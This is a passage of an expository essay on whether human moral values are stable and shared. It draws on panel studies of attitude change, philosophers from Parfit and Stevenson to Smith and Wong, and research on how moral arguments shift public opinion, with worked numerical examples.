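Keswani and colleagues made the more useful comparison and found that the models agreed less as the time between two sessions increased, but the correlation was only −0.12. They pooled everyone's sessions, so the correlation could partly reflect people with noisier answers leaving longer gaps between sessions. They also report that the weights of the 153 least stable people shifted a lot, but they measured this by adding up the changes from each session to the next. That total can only grow, so noise would increase it too.

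Another of their results is harder to attribute to constant noise. They trained a program on each person's answers from one session and used it to predict that person's later answers. In three of the four tests, the predictions for the least stable people got worse as time passed. So there was probably some drift, at least in this group.

Drift in people's choices doesn't necessarily mean that their values changed. About half of the participants gradually relied more on the features that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they cared about, or getting tired and taking a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues say that researchers can't tell which from people's choices alone.

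### Change over years

Two weeks is a short time for values to change. Sociologists have followed people for longer, mostly by asking them about general attitudes and values.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models of how people answer the same survey question over the years:

- **Active updating:** this year's answer = the previous answer + new influences.
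- **Settled dispositions:** this year's answer = a fixed baseline + temporary influences.

Suppose an interviewer for the survey asks Ana whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home. On a scale from 1 to 4, she answers 4 in the first interview and 2 in the second. If she is updating, the best prediction for her third answer is 2, because her first answer no longer matters. If she has a settled disposition, the best prediction is closer to 3, because both answers are equally good clues to her baseline.

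Kiley and Vaisey tested the models on Americans' answers to 183 questions from the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed but fit the settled dispositions model better. Most of the change they observed was temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people than older people, and in public behavior, such as going to church, than in private attitudes.

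The survey followed each person for only about four years, which may be too short. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that studies of this length conflict with a growing number of longer ones, which find that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions. According to *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz has suggested that adults' values change because of physical decline, personal events such as marriage or retirement, and events that affect a whole society, such as war. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023), Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues studied long-running surveys of German peace activists and of the general population, and found that people's values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than in their youth.

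*When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide*, a four-year study of college students, looked at moral judgment more directly. It reports a correlation of 0.52 between students' sense of moral obligation in their first and final years, and 0.53 for their moral decisions. The statistical method removes random measurement error, so noise alone shouldn't explain correlations this far below 1, and some students must have changed more than others. The correlations could miss a change that all the students shared. If every student had come to take honesty more seriously by the same amount, that change wouldn't lower the correlation.

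Ana's function may therefore predict her judgments next month, but researchers shouldn't expect the same weights to work for her whole life. If they combine answers she gave over twenty years, they may find contradictions even if she was consistent at every age.

### Why a maximizer would resist change

Someone who maximizes a utility function normally has a reason to keep it. Suppose a pill would swap Ana's two weights. After taking it, she would spend Saturdays like this one with her friend and be quite content. But she has to use her current weights to decide whether to take it, and by those weights each such Saturday would be 10 points worse. She should refuse unless she gets something good enough in return.

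In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who acts on this reasoning. The nobleman has socialist ideals, knows that he will inherit a large estate, and expects to grow more conservative with age. To stop his older self from keeping the land, he signs a document that gives it to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to.

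Other people try to change their values. They look for teachers, join churches or read novels about lives unlike their own, hoping to become better people. Much of this is compatible with a fixed utility function. A man who wants more patience with his children may already give their feelings plenty of weight and only want to stop losing his temper. Ana may also suspect that 0.55 is the wrong weight and want to find the right one. She might then welcome a good argument for swapping her weights but refuse a pill that would swap them.

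Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) describes a change that is harder to explain in this way, in which people work to acquire a value they don't yet have. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music. For now the music bores her, so she keeps herself listening by thinking about her grade or promising herself chocolate. These can't be her only reasons, because she would be disappointed to get the grade and remain bored. But she can't fully explain what else she wants, because she would need to appreciate the music already to see what is good about it. Callard calls such a reason proleptic, meaning that the student knows it is inadequate and expects to have a better one later.

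A defender of utility functions could say that the student already wants to become someone who appreciates music. If her teacher's enthusiasm makes her 70 percent confident that the class will be worth the effort, we can calculate its expected utility. This adequately describes her decision to enroll. But she must be judging "worth the effort" by a ranking she hopes to have one day, because the music itself scores close to zero in her present one.

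Ana could be in the same position with forgiveness. It now looks to her like letting people get away with things. She suspects that a colleague who forgives easily understands something she doesn't, so she tries forgiving people to find out what it is. If she succeeds, her later utility function will provide a better explanation of why forgiveness was worth trying than her present one can.

### Choosing between present and future values

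L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that we can't make some choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how good it would be. Someone deciding whether to have a first child can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she values. Even if she could predict the change, it isn't obvious whether she should judge the outcome by the values she has now or by those she would have later. Paul suggests that she ask herself whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences would be.

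Critics reply that she can learn a lot from other parents. Decision theorists routinely deal with ignorance by averaging over the possibilities, and most people are happy to choose a medical treatment based on how it worked for others. Paul objects that a person who chose her life by such averages would be ignoring her own perspective. The critics seem right that ignorance alone needn't prevent a sensible choice, but they don't explain which values she should use to make it.

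The satisfaction a person would feel afterwards is an especially poor guide to moral choices. If Ana learns that people who join a certain firm usually become ruthless and are very happy about it, she might consider their happiness part of the problem.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people take account of their past, present and future values together. He treats a person's selves at different times rather like members of a group, each with a utility function of its own, and takes a weighted sum:

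value of an option = the sum of each self's weight × that self's utility for the option.

Suppose Ana could spend two years working in a refugee camp far from her family. She expects this to make her care more about strangers and less about living near her brother. When she was younger, she was determined never to move away from him.

| Self | Weight | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past Ana | 0.2 | 20 | 80 |
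| Present Ana | 0.5 | 45 | 60 |
| Future Ana | 0.3 | 95 | 65 |

The last row rates each option as Ana would if she had chosen it. An Ana who went would rate going at 95, and an Ana who stayed would rate staying at 65. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, going is worth 4 + 22.5 + 28.5 = 55 and staying is worth 16 + 30 + 19.5 = 65.5, so she should stay. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, going is worth 72.5 and staying is worth 65, so she should go.

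The answer depends on weights that Ana has to choose. She also needs a common scale for her selves, just as she did for her modules. The sum can also reward corruption, because if the Ana who joined the ruthless firm would rate joining it at 100, that rating counts in favor of joining. Ana could give that self very little weight because its values are bad, but then her present values would determine how much each future self counts.

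Pettigrew's method would give Ana a utility function for her decision about the camp. Whether she would still have the same one in ten years depends on how she sets the weights. If Ana at thirty always gets a weight of 0.5 and Ana at forty always gets 0.3, the total is the same at whatever age she calculates it. If her present self always gets the largest weight, the weights change as she ages, and so does the total.

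### Whether a higher function governs the changes

Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that preference is too static a concept to define what people value. In economics, a preference is a black box that maps the state of a person and of the world to a choice. It doesn't explain why she makes that choice, so we can't use it to predict how her values will develop or what she will think about a new situation.

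For example, American law used to hold that landowners owned everything above their land, without limit. After the invention of the airplane, they could have sued every airline that flew over their land. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that landowners lost little from the decision and that it made a new kind of travel possible. If so, we could see the decision as applying old values to new facts. But someone who knew only that people had preferred unlimited ownership couldn't have worked that out.

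Sotala proposes that values are concepts people have come to associate with reward, so that they feel good or bad in themselves. On this account, a new experience can create a value by attaching a feeling to a concept, and the value can outlast whatever reward produced it. The order of a person's experiences may also affect their values. If Ana chooses loyalty over fairness in one conflict, her sense of fairness may weaken, which could affect how she settles the next. If she had faced the two conflicts in the opposite order, she might have ended up with different values.

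Sotala himself says this account isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions. His criticism of preference is fair, but it doesn't show that people lack utility functions. Ana could have a definite utility function that accurately describes her values today, and we would need a separate theory of how it will change.

Someone who thinks Ana has a single lasting function could try to base that theory on her higher-order preferences, her preferences about her own preferences. Sotala mentions Harry Frankfurt's 1971 example of an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Perhaps Ana has a higher-order function that ranks all the sets of weights she might have. Her weights could then change many times while that function stayed the same.

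Higher-order preferences explain planned changes well. If Ana thinks she is too harsh and spends a year learning to be gentler, her higher-order preference explains why she welcomed a change that a simple maximizer would have resisted. Higher-order preferences are less helpful for explaining changes that nobody chose, such as those that follow a bereavement or a new group of friends. Ana might approve of such a change afterwards, but the change itself could have caused her approval. Someone who loses her religion may stop being devout and stop wanting to be devout at the same time, so her higher-order preferences change too. A defender could add a third function to rank the higher-order preferences, but that function could also change.

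Another problem is that Callard's student can't rank the values she is trying to acquire, because she doesn't understand them yet. Her higher-order function could instead rank sets of values by how she came to have them, with those she reached by learning and careful reflection at the top. That is a reasonable ideal, but if Sotala is right that order matters, equally careful reflection could lead her to several different sets of values, and the function would rank them equally.

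A defender could avoid all these problems by saying that Ana's higher-order function gives the top rank to whatever values she ends up with. Such a function would fit any life, so it would be as uninformative as one that assigns 1 to whatever she does.

Researchers could test a less empty version by asking people which changes in their own values they would welcome, then asking them the same questions again ten years later. If their weights had changed as they wanted, and their answers about which changes they would welcome had stayed the same, that would be good evidence for a lasting higher-order function. If those answers had changed as much as the weights, a higher-order function would be no more permanent than the one it was supposed to govern.

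## What two people disagree about if each has their own values

Even if a lasting function governed every change in Ana's values, her neighbor could have a different one. It would then be unclear what they disagreed about.

Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. If "wrong" means "ranked low by my values", Bob has said that his values rank abortion low, and Sally has said that hers don't. Both statements can be true, just as Bob can be hungry while Sally isn't. They may well keep arguing even though neither has contradicted the other, which philosophers call talking past each other.

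In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), the philosopher Charles Stevenson objected that two people couldn't disagree about what is good if "good" meant "desired by me", a definition he attributed to Thomas Hobbes. One person's "This is good" would mean that she desires it, another's "No, it isn't" would mean that he doesn't, and only a confusion about pronouns could make them think they disagreed. If "good" instead meant "desired by my community", people from different communities still couldn't disagree about what is good, and someone who condemned slavery in a society that wanted it would be wrong by definition.

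If morality resembles a utility function, each person has their own, but two people may still be disagreeing about the same thing. A utility function only represents how someone ranks things, and that person may be trying to rank them by something that doesn't depend on her. If Ana ranks mountains by how tall she thinks they are, her ranking can be complete and transitive even if she is mistaken about their heights. Whether moral rankings are like this depends on what people are doing when they call something wrong.

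### Disagreement in attitude

Stevenson thought that people can disagree without either having a false belief. Suppose one person wants to go to the cinema tonight and another to the symphony. They disagree because their wishes conflict and neither is content to leave the other's unchanged. Stevenson called this disagreement in interest, and later disagreement in attitude.

On his view, Bob is mainly trying to get Sally to share his disapproval of abortion, not reporting it. He will feel he has failed if she merely accepts that he disapproves. Facts still matter, because what people want depends partly on what they believe. The person who wants to see a film can mention that Greta Garbo is in it, and the other can reply that Toscanini is conducting the concert.

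Facts may not be enough to resolve a moral disagreement, though. Stevenson imagined a sympathetic man and a cold one who know everything about the effects of paying benefits to the unemployed and still disagree about whether to pay them. He thought no rational method could settle their disagreement. But the sympathetic man could describe the suffering of the poor so movingly that the cold man came to care about it, and Stevenson saw nothing wrong with that.

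This explains why moral arguments get heated and continue even after each person knows exactly what the other thinks. Bob wants Sally to disapprove of abortion, but he also thinks she is mistaken, and a pill that made her disapprove wouldn't show that she was.

The philosopher Peter Geach raised another objection. Sally can accept that if abortion is wrong, then paying for one is wrong, without expressing any disapproval of abortion. If Bob then convinced her that abortion was wrong, she would have to conclude that paying for one was wrong too. That reasoning works only if "wrong" means the same thing throughout, so Stevenson needs to explain what the word means when nobody is using it to disapprove. Later philosophers, including Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, have tried to explain this, but philosophers still disagree about whether they have succeeded.

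### A standard that neither person knows well

If Bob and Sally were both trying to apply the same standard, they could be mistaken about it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a view of this kind against the philosopher Richard Chappell in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008). Chappell had objected that if Bob's "wrong" refers to Bob's own norms, and those norms prohibit abortion, Sally has nothing left to deny when Bob calls abortion wrong.

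Yudkowsky replies that Bob can be wrong about what his own norms imply. He compares a person's morality to a short computer program whose output is hard to work out. For example, Bob may falsely believe fetuses are aware of the world around them. He may have decided what counts as a person while he was confused about consciousness. Or his religious upbringing may be swaying him even though he has decided it shouldn't.

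Sally thinks most people would agree with her if they knew what she knows and had heard the same arguments. Bob thinks the same about his own view, so at least one of them is mistaken. Their standards don't have to be identical, only similar enough to lead to the same answer about abortion. This account fits the evidence that people often can't state the moral distinctions they apply, and it explains why they might learn about their own values from an opponent.

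If Bob's and Sally's standards do give different answers, however, the two only think they disagree, and Yudkowsky accepts this. An agent that wanted only paperclips and one that wanted only pencils would act differently without disagreeing. He thinks it would be extreme to say the same of two humans. He suggests that even a psychopath shares a standard with other people if the psychopath, once fully informed, would choose to take a pill that made him care about them.

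But some psychopaths might not take the pill, and ordinary people may also have different standards from one another. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked another whether facts about the brains of cattle could bring the two of them to agree about eating steak. The second reader replied that they already accepted those facts and still thought eating steak was a good idea.

Chappell made a further objection in the comments. Suppose Bob is so stubborn that no fact or argument could change his mind. Chappell would still say Bob can be mistaken, but it is hard to see how Yudkowsky could say so if Bob's standard is whatever he would accept after hearing the facts and arguments. Yudkowsky could define the standard by what Bob would accept if he were less stubborn. He would then have to explain why stubbornness is a defect in Bob's reasoning and not a sign of how much he values the fetus's life.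 Armstrong and Mindermann raised the same problem about telling values from biases.

### Whether fully rational people would agree

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith made the stronger claim that everyone would want the same things if they were fully rational. As Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Smith's fully rational person has every relevant true belief and no false ones, imagines her options vividly, and tries to make her desires coherent. On Smith's view, Bob and Sally would be disagreeing about what everyone would want if they were fully rational.

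Smith means every possible rational being. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, they would all agree, but only by accident, since people with other desires would have a different morality.

Smith doesn't expect rational people to share every taste. A beer drinker can agree that wine lovers should go to the bar with good wine, because that is what he would want for himself if he loved wine. Sobel uses a distinction of Gibbard's to reply that ideals differ from tastes. Gibbard is willing to eat spinach, which he dislikes, if he ever comes to like it, but he opposes cruelty even in a situation where he would want to be cruel. Smith therefore needs rational people to agree both on which of their preferences are ideals and on the ideals themselves.

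Smith's main evidence in *The Moral Problem* is that people have ended entrenched moral disputes partly by arguing. He infers that they could probably end the remaining ones too. Sobel answers that much of this agreement came from bad arguments, or from arguing with people in no position to object. Many of those who came to agree also shared a moral vocabulary and education from the start. Argument may help such people discover that they agree, but this is little evidence that it could bring people who start with radically different values to agree.

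Smith also argued that if reasons depended on each person's own desires, people who discussed reasons would be talking about different things. Sobel points out that two people can discuss what Ana has reason to do even if that depends on her desires, just as they can discuss what red wine does to her body. Sobel's reply works well for advice, but it doesn't explain what Bob and Sally disagree about, since Bob thinks abortion is wrong whatever the person having one wants.

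Requiring everyone to agree also means that a single exception could cast doubt on all of morality. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* discusses Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no reason not to harm people outside his organization. If such a man could be fully rational, Smith's account would give everyone grounds to doubt that any moral facts exist.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now agrees that his argument for convergence failed. He imagines a utilitarian and one of her opponents, both excellent philosophers, who each examine the other's premises and reject them. To say which of them reasoned badly, he would need to know what ideal reasoners want, which is what he was trying to establish.

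His new argument starts from what an agent is. He thinks agents can be better or worse as agents, much as parasites are better or worse as parasites depending on how well they live off their hosts. He argues that all reflective agents have the same moral obligations because of what being an ideal agent involves. But no one has a reason to become a parasite just because a tapeworm is an excellent one. David Enoch has raised a similar worry about arguments of this kind, since Bob could ask why he should care about being a good agent.

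### How the order of learning could matter

Yudkowsky and Smith both rely on idealized values, the values a person would have after learning the relevant facts and reflecting well. In the 1990s, Sobel and Connie Rosati separately questioned whether anyone could be informed in the way such theories require. To know what it is like to be a nun or a soldier, Ana might have to live as one. If she tried both lives, the first would affect how she experienced the second. Sobel considered having her forget each life before starting the next and then remember them all at once, but he doubted that she would be a good judge afterward. Rosati doubted that one person could take up so many points of view and still have the authority to say what was good for Ana.

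Even a few experiences could lead a person to different values if they came in a different order. Suppose Ana gives fairness and loyalty a weight of 0.5 each, and every vivid experience moves her weight on fairness halfway toward either 0 or 1. Meeting people who lost their savings to a swindler raises it to 0.75, and then meeting a family that an informer betrayed lowers it to 0.375. If she meets the family first, her weight on fairness falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625, so it ends up above 0.5 instead of below it.

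This rule is invented, and under some other rules the order wouldn't matter. If Ana averaged all her experiences, for example, she would reach the same weight either way. But in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, order affected even professional philosophers' judgments, so careful reflection may not always remove the effect.

We could define Ana's idealized values as only those she would reach by every reasonable route. She might condemn torture whichever route she took, but give loyalty more weight on some routes than on others. Her idealized ranking would then be incomplete. If Bob's and Sally's rankings were incomplete too, there might be no answer about abortion for either of them to find.

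Someone might reach coherent values that seem mad to everyone else. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, which Parfit thought plainly irrational. Sharon Street disagrees. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to her, explains that if the man starts to care about the pain as soon as Tuesday arrives, his earlier and later selves conflict. But if he doesn't mind the pain on Tuesday either, Street thinks he is just very strange and isn't making a mistake. She says much the same about a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. In her view, he has no reason to stop himself, even though other people have excellent reasons to stop him.

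If Street is right, Smith can't expect every rational being to agree. Street's examples are less of a problem for Yudkowsky, whose view only requires Bob and Sally to be fairly similar. But they still leave him with Joe Carlsmith's question in *Subjectivism and moral authority* of whether morality can have the authority it seems to have if what people should do depends on what they happen to care about.

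### Arguing within a framework

Harman had a simpler explanation of how people with different desires can argue. In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), he claimed that what a person morally ought to do depends on an implicit agreement with others, much as whether a dog is large depends on which dogs we compare it with. Two people who share an agreement can argue about what it implies or how to change it.

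Harman thought this explained why most people consider it worse to harm someone than to refuse to help. The rich and the poor both gain from a rule against harm, but the rich have less to gain from a strong duty to help, so the two groups would settle on a strong rule against harm and a weaker duty to help. The explanation is ingenious, but as Smith points out, the theory also implies that powerful, selfish people who don't need to cooperate with others have no moral obligations. Harman accepted something close to this. He thought people could call Hitler evil, but that it sounded odd to say Hitler ought not to have ordered the murder of the Jews.

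David Wong's relativism is more moderate. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he argues that a morality must make cooperation possible and help people lead worthwhile lives. Many possible moralities fail to do this, but more than one succeeds. Some societies put relationships and community first, and others put individual rights first, although people in each can see the point of what the other values. Wong thinks someone who really understands the other side may stop believing that her own priorities are the only correct ones.

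On Wong's view, people can show that a morality is inadequate, so a critic of slavery can do more than accuse slaveholders of breaking their own rules. But if Bob and Sally disagree about abortion because they accept different moralities, and both moralities are adequate, neither has to be mistaken.

### Facts that depend on nobody's values

*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* defines moral realism as the view that moral judgments can be true or false, that some are true, and that what makes them true is independent of human attitudes and practices. If realism is true, Bob and Sally contradict each other in the ordinary way, because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's ranking. Bob can be wrong even if nobody could ever convince him, and everyone who has ever lived could be wrong too.

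Some realists expect informed, rational people to agree eventually, but others, as Smith notes, don't think realism requires this. They can ignore most objections to convergence, but they have to explain how anyone could discover moral facts that careful reasoning might never reveal.

Realists also need to explain how Bob and Sally can be talking about the same thing. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet whose people use "right" to guide their lives, as people on Earth do, but apply it to different acts. Suppose welfare explains how people use the word on Earth, and respect for rules explains how people use it on the other planet. Visitors from Earth would think the two populations disagreed about morality. But if "right" refers to whatever explains how a population uses it, the two populations mean different things by the word and aren't disagreeing. Realists can avoid this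 problem by rejecting that theory of meaning, but they must then explain what makes the word refer to the same thing on both planets.

### What inner conflict adds

The example of Bob and Sally so far would work the same way if each had only one value. Most people have several, so their opponents have more values to appeal to in an argument.

Suppose Ana and her colleague Marek discover that their boss, who gave them both their first jobs, has been charging elderly clients for visits that never took place. Ana thinks they should report him, and Marek thinks that would be wrong. They agree about how each option scores on fairness and loyalty, but Ana gives fairness a weight of 0.6 and Marek gives it 0.4. Each puts the remaining weight on loyalty.

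| Option | Fairness | Loyalty | Ana's total | Marek's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report him | 80 | 20 | 56 | 44 |
| Say nothing | 20 | 90 | 48 | 62 |

Ana might start with the victims. Marek assumed these clients were rich, but she tells him one of them has been going without heating to pay her bills. His fairness score for saying nothing drops to 5, but the option's total falls only to 56, so he still prefers it.

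She would do better to appeal to loyalty, which matters more to Marek. If the boss plans to blame a junior colleague for the false bills, saying nothing would betray that colleague. Suppose this lowers the loyalty score for saying nothing from 90 to 50. Even without the news about the heating, and with Marek's weights unchanged, saying nothing is now worth 8 + 30 = 38 to him. Reporting is worth 44, so he changes his mind.

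They could also look for another option, such as giving the boss a week to repay the clients and confess. If this scores 70 on both values, it is worth 70 to each of them, more than the option each preferred before. They no longer have to agree about whether fairness or loyalty matters more.

Or Ana could remind Marek that he thinks a teacher should report a friend for selling exam answers. If that case has the same scores as this one, his judgment about the teacher requires a weight on fairness above 7/13, or about 0.54. He then has to change one of his judgments or find a difference between the cases. Perhaps the boss hired him when nobody else would, and the teacher owes her friend nothing comparable. Changing either judgment would make the two consistent, so Ana might instead persuade him that the teacher should keep quiet.

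None of these arguments would work on someone who cared about neither fairness nor loyalty. Ana could only threaten or bargain with him. Arguments can also fail when two people use the same word for different values. If Marek's loyalty extends only to people who have helped him, the junior colleague's troubles won't matter to him as a question of loyalty.

People can argue about a disagreement more easily when each of them is also torn between values. But this doesn't show that morality consists of separate modules, because two people whose utility functions include both fairness and loyalty could argue in exactly the same way.

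Now suppose the boss isn't blaming anyone else and has refused to repay the clients, and Marek has explained why the teacher's case is different. Marek and Ana agree on every score and differ only in their weights. Stevenson would say that they still disagree, because each wants to change the other's attitude. Yudkowsky would say that they may have misjudged a standard they share, and that if they don't share one, they only seem to disagree. On Smith's account, at least one of them would change their weights if they were fully rational. Harman and Wong would allow that there may be no further fact to settle the matter, while a realist could say that one or both of them have the wrong weights.

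### Reasons and influence

Ana might still get Marek to change how he weighs his values. She could take him to meet the woman who can't afford her heating, so that he sees what the fraud has done to her. If the visit changed what Marek cared about without changing any of his beliefs, Stevenson would call it persuasion rather than a rational method. On Smith's account, vividly imagining the options is part of deliberating well, so the visit could make Marek more rational.

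The visit seems to give him a reason if it helps him appreciate something he had known only in the abstract. But then he should also imagine the boss's children visiting their father in prison. If Ana made sure he saw only one side, she would be managing his attention, even if everything he saw was true.

A method of persuasion that worked equally well for either conclusion would also be suspicious. In 2013 Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young reported that people who had written about the importance of fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than people who had written about loyalty. Both groups may have had good reasons in mind, but the experimenters chose which reasons they thought about.

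Marek could ask himself whether he would keep his new weight if he knew exactly how he came to have it. This check is useful, but the visit might also have changed the standards he uses to judge the change. A better test would be to hear both sides in both orders, which no one person can do without remembering the first attempt. Suppose each visit moves him halfway toward an extreme, as in Ana's case. Starting at 0.4, he ends at 0.35 and keeps quiet if he sees the client first, but ends at 0.6 and reports the fraud if he sees the boss's family first. Ana could win the argument just by arranging for him to meet the client last.

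## Does moral argument bring people in one culture closer together?

Nobody can choose what a whole society hears in the way Ana can choose what Marek sees. Over the years people hear arguments from every side and in every order, so the accidents that might decide Marek's view could cancel out. Whether people would then agree depends partly on what we count as agreement.

### Verdicts, considerations and weights

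People agree on a verdict when they judge the same option right. They agree on considerations when they think the same things count for or against it. They agree on weights when they would also trade those things off at the same rate.

Ana and Marek would both have been happy to give their boss a week to repay his clients, although she gave more weight to fairness and he to loyalty. Two people who weigh these values identically could still reach opposite verdicts if only one of them knows that a client can't afford heating.

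Pollsters usually ask only for verdicts. But a shared verdict is less secure when people weigh the values behind it differently, because new facts can easily lead them to disagree. Ana and Marek disagreed again once the boss refused to repay the money.

### Learning weights from other people

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, modeled how people acquire their weights in the first place. In their model, a person's moral theory is a utility function that includes other people's welfare. She has a weight for each of six categories: herself, her family, her group, everyone, people she has a history of cooperating with, and members of a wider cooperative community. She values another person's welfare by

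the sum of the weights for every category that person belongs to + any personal attachment.

A child can't observe these weights, so she infers them from what people do. If her mother often gives up an evening for one cousin but never for a stranger, the child can guess how her mother would treat a cousin she has never met.

The child then sets her own weights, partly by matching those of people she values. Matching gives her an average of their weights, with the people she values more counting for more. Suppose she values her mother three times as much as a neighbor, and her mother's weight on family is 0.6 while the neighbor's is 0.2. Matching would then give her a weight of (3 × 0.6 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.5.

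If everyone valued everyone else, this averaging would bring a society's weights together over the generations. But children who are strongly attached to their parents mostly copy them, so differences between families survive. People who value only their own group average their weights only with other members', so two groups could each become more uniform without getting any closer to each other.

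Averaging also can't explain how people come to value outsiders whom nobody valued before. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore add a second process, in which people adjust their weights to fit their feelings about particular individuals. Suppose Marek values members of his group at 0.7, of which 0.6 is for belonging to the group and 0.1 is for being a person. He knows three outsiders and values each at 0.1. Then he becomes close to one of them and values her at 0.7 too. The weights that best fit his feelings are now 0.3 for being a person, the average for the three outsiders, and 0.4 for belonging to the group. This raises the weight he gives the other two outsiders from 0.1 to 0.3, although his feelings about them haven't changed.

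One simulation began with a society of 20 people in two groups who cared mainly about their family and group. When a quarter of each generation became attached to someone chosen at random, impartial weights prevailed after three generations. When people mostly became attached to those they already mixed with, this took about ten generations. When they formed attachments but didn't adjust their weights to fit, their morality barely changed.

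These simulations show what could happen, and the researchers call them a first attempt. Both groups started with similar values, so we can't tell what would happen between groups that disagreed. Feelings can also make people less impartial. In another simulation, an impartial person who came to hate an outsider shifted weight back to her own group. Someone like Marek could also decide that his new friend is an exception, or live with the inconsistency.

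Nobody in the simulations argues, so people's weights could converge without argument. In practice, affection may help arguments persuade people. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2023) cites Republicans such as Rob Portman and Dick Cheney, who supported same-sex marriage after learning that someone they loved was gay. It suggests that people take arguments seriously only from those they trust and respect.

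### Arguments that nearly everyone accepts

Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and their colleagues think argument has a larger effect. They take the categories in their moral argument theory from moral foundations theory. In this theory, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty persuade people of all kinds, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives. On most issues, one side has more support from arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, and the researchers call this its argument advantage.

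Suppose a town has equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and half of each group supports a reform that has the argument advantage. Each month, everyone hears an argument from a randomly chosen resident. People who hear an argument against their current view switch sides 20 percent of the time, except for liberals who support the reform, who switch only 12 percent of the time.

Out of every 100 liberals, 25 opponents of the reform hear an argument for it, and 5 of them switch. Another 25 who support it hear an argument against it, and 3 of them switch. Support among liberals rises to 52 percent. Among conservatives, 5 people switch in each direction, so support stays at 50 percent. The next month, arguments for the reform are slightly more common, and conservatives start shifting toward the reform too. After 15 months, about 70 percent of liberals and 61 percent of conservatives support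 it. From then on, the gap between the two groups slowly closes.

Strimling and three colleagues first tested the theory against American polls in 2019. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports that they studied 74 issues and found that opinions gained ground faster the more closely they were connected to harm and fairness. Support for same-sex marriage grew quickly because its opponents relied on arguments about authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moved more slowly because both sides had strong arguments.

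In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. They asked 965 people in Greece and the United States how well arguments supported each side, then compared the answers with decades of international surveys. The correlation between an opinion's argument advantage and how fast it gained support was 0.87 for ten issues from one set of surveys and 0.54 for fifteen issues from another. For all 33 issues it was 0.63, so argument advantage accounted for about 40 percent of the variation.

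Acceptance of homosexuality increased the most. The ratio of people who accepted it to people who didn't nearly doubled every ten years. The clearest failure was on giving immigrants the same rights as citizens, which had one of the largest argument advantages but lost support. The 33 issues also overlap, with two questions about homosexuality and several about abortion, so they provide fewer than 33 separate tests.

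The same opinions would have gained support without argument if people had grown richer and come to care more about individual freedom than tradition. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* mentions several theories of this kind, including one in which ideas spread through a shared global culture. In these theories, people change how much weight they give to different values, whereas in Strimling's model they change their verdicts but remain as liberal or conservative as they were.

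In *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) looked for a more direct link to discussion in two American surveys with about 22,000 respondents. Liberals who often discussed politics held more liberal moral opinions than liberals who rarely did, especially where the argument advantage was large. Among conservatives, discussion made little difference. The theory predicts this, but the reason may instead be that committed liberals enjoy talking about politics more. The result also means that liberals and conservatives who often discuss politics are further apart than those who don't.

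Even if arguments move opinion in one direction, people may not end up agreeing more. According to Gallup, 27 percent of Americans supported same-sex marriage in 1996 and 68 percent did in 2025. The chance that two randomly chosen Americans disagreed about it rose from 39 percent (2 × 0.27 × 0.73) to 44 percent (2 × 0.68 × 0.32). A society that moves from near-universal rejection to near-universal acceptance has to pass through a long period of disagreement, and opinion could stop shifting before that period ends.

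### Whether opponents recognize each other's arguments

Moral argument theory assumes that people on both sides of an issue can tell which arguments support which opinion. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*. They asked people for their view on an issue, then showed them a list of arguments. Participants ticked the arguments that supported their own view, and then those they expected an opponent to choose.

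The researchers calculated how often each group linked each type of argument to each opinion, then measured how closely the groups' figures matched. A score of 1 would be a perfect match, but even groups that agree completely would probably score below 1 because of random variation between samples. The last column shows the score the researchers would expect from such groups.

| Groups compared | Agreement | Expected if they fully agreed |
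|---|---|---|
| American liberals and conservatives | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Opponents on each issue, United States | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Opponents on each issue, United Kingdom | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Opponents on each issue, Israel | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Opponents on each issue, Brazil | 0.53 | 0.72 |

American liberals and conservatives agreed almost perfectly about which arguments go with which opinions. Opposing groups in Israel and Brazil agreed less, but still substantially. These are group averages, so individuals within each group could have differed.

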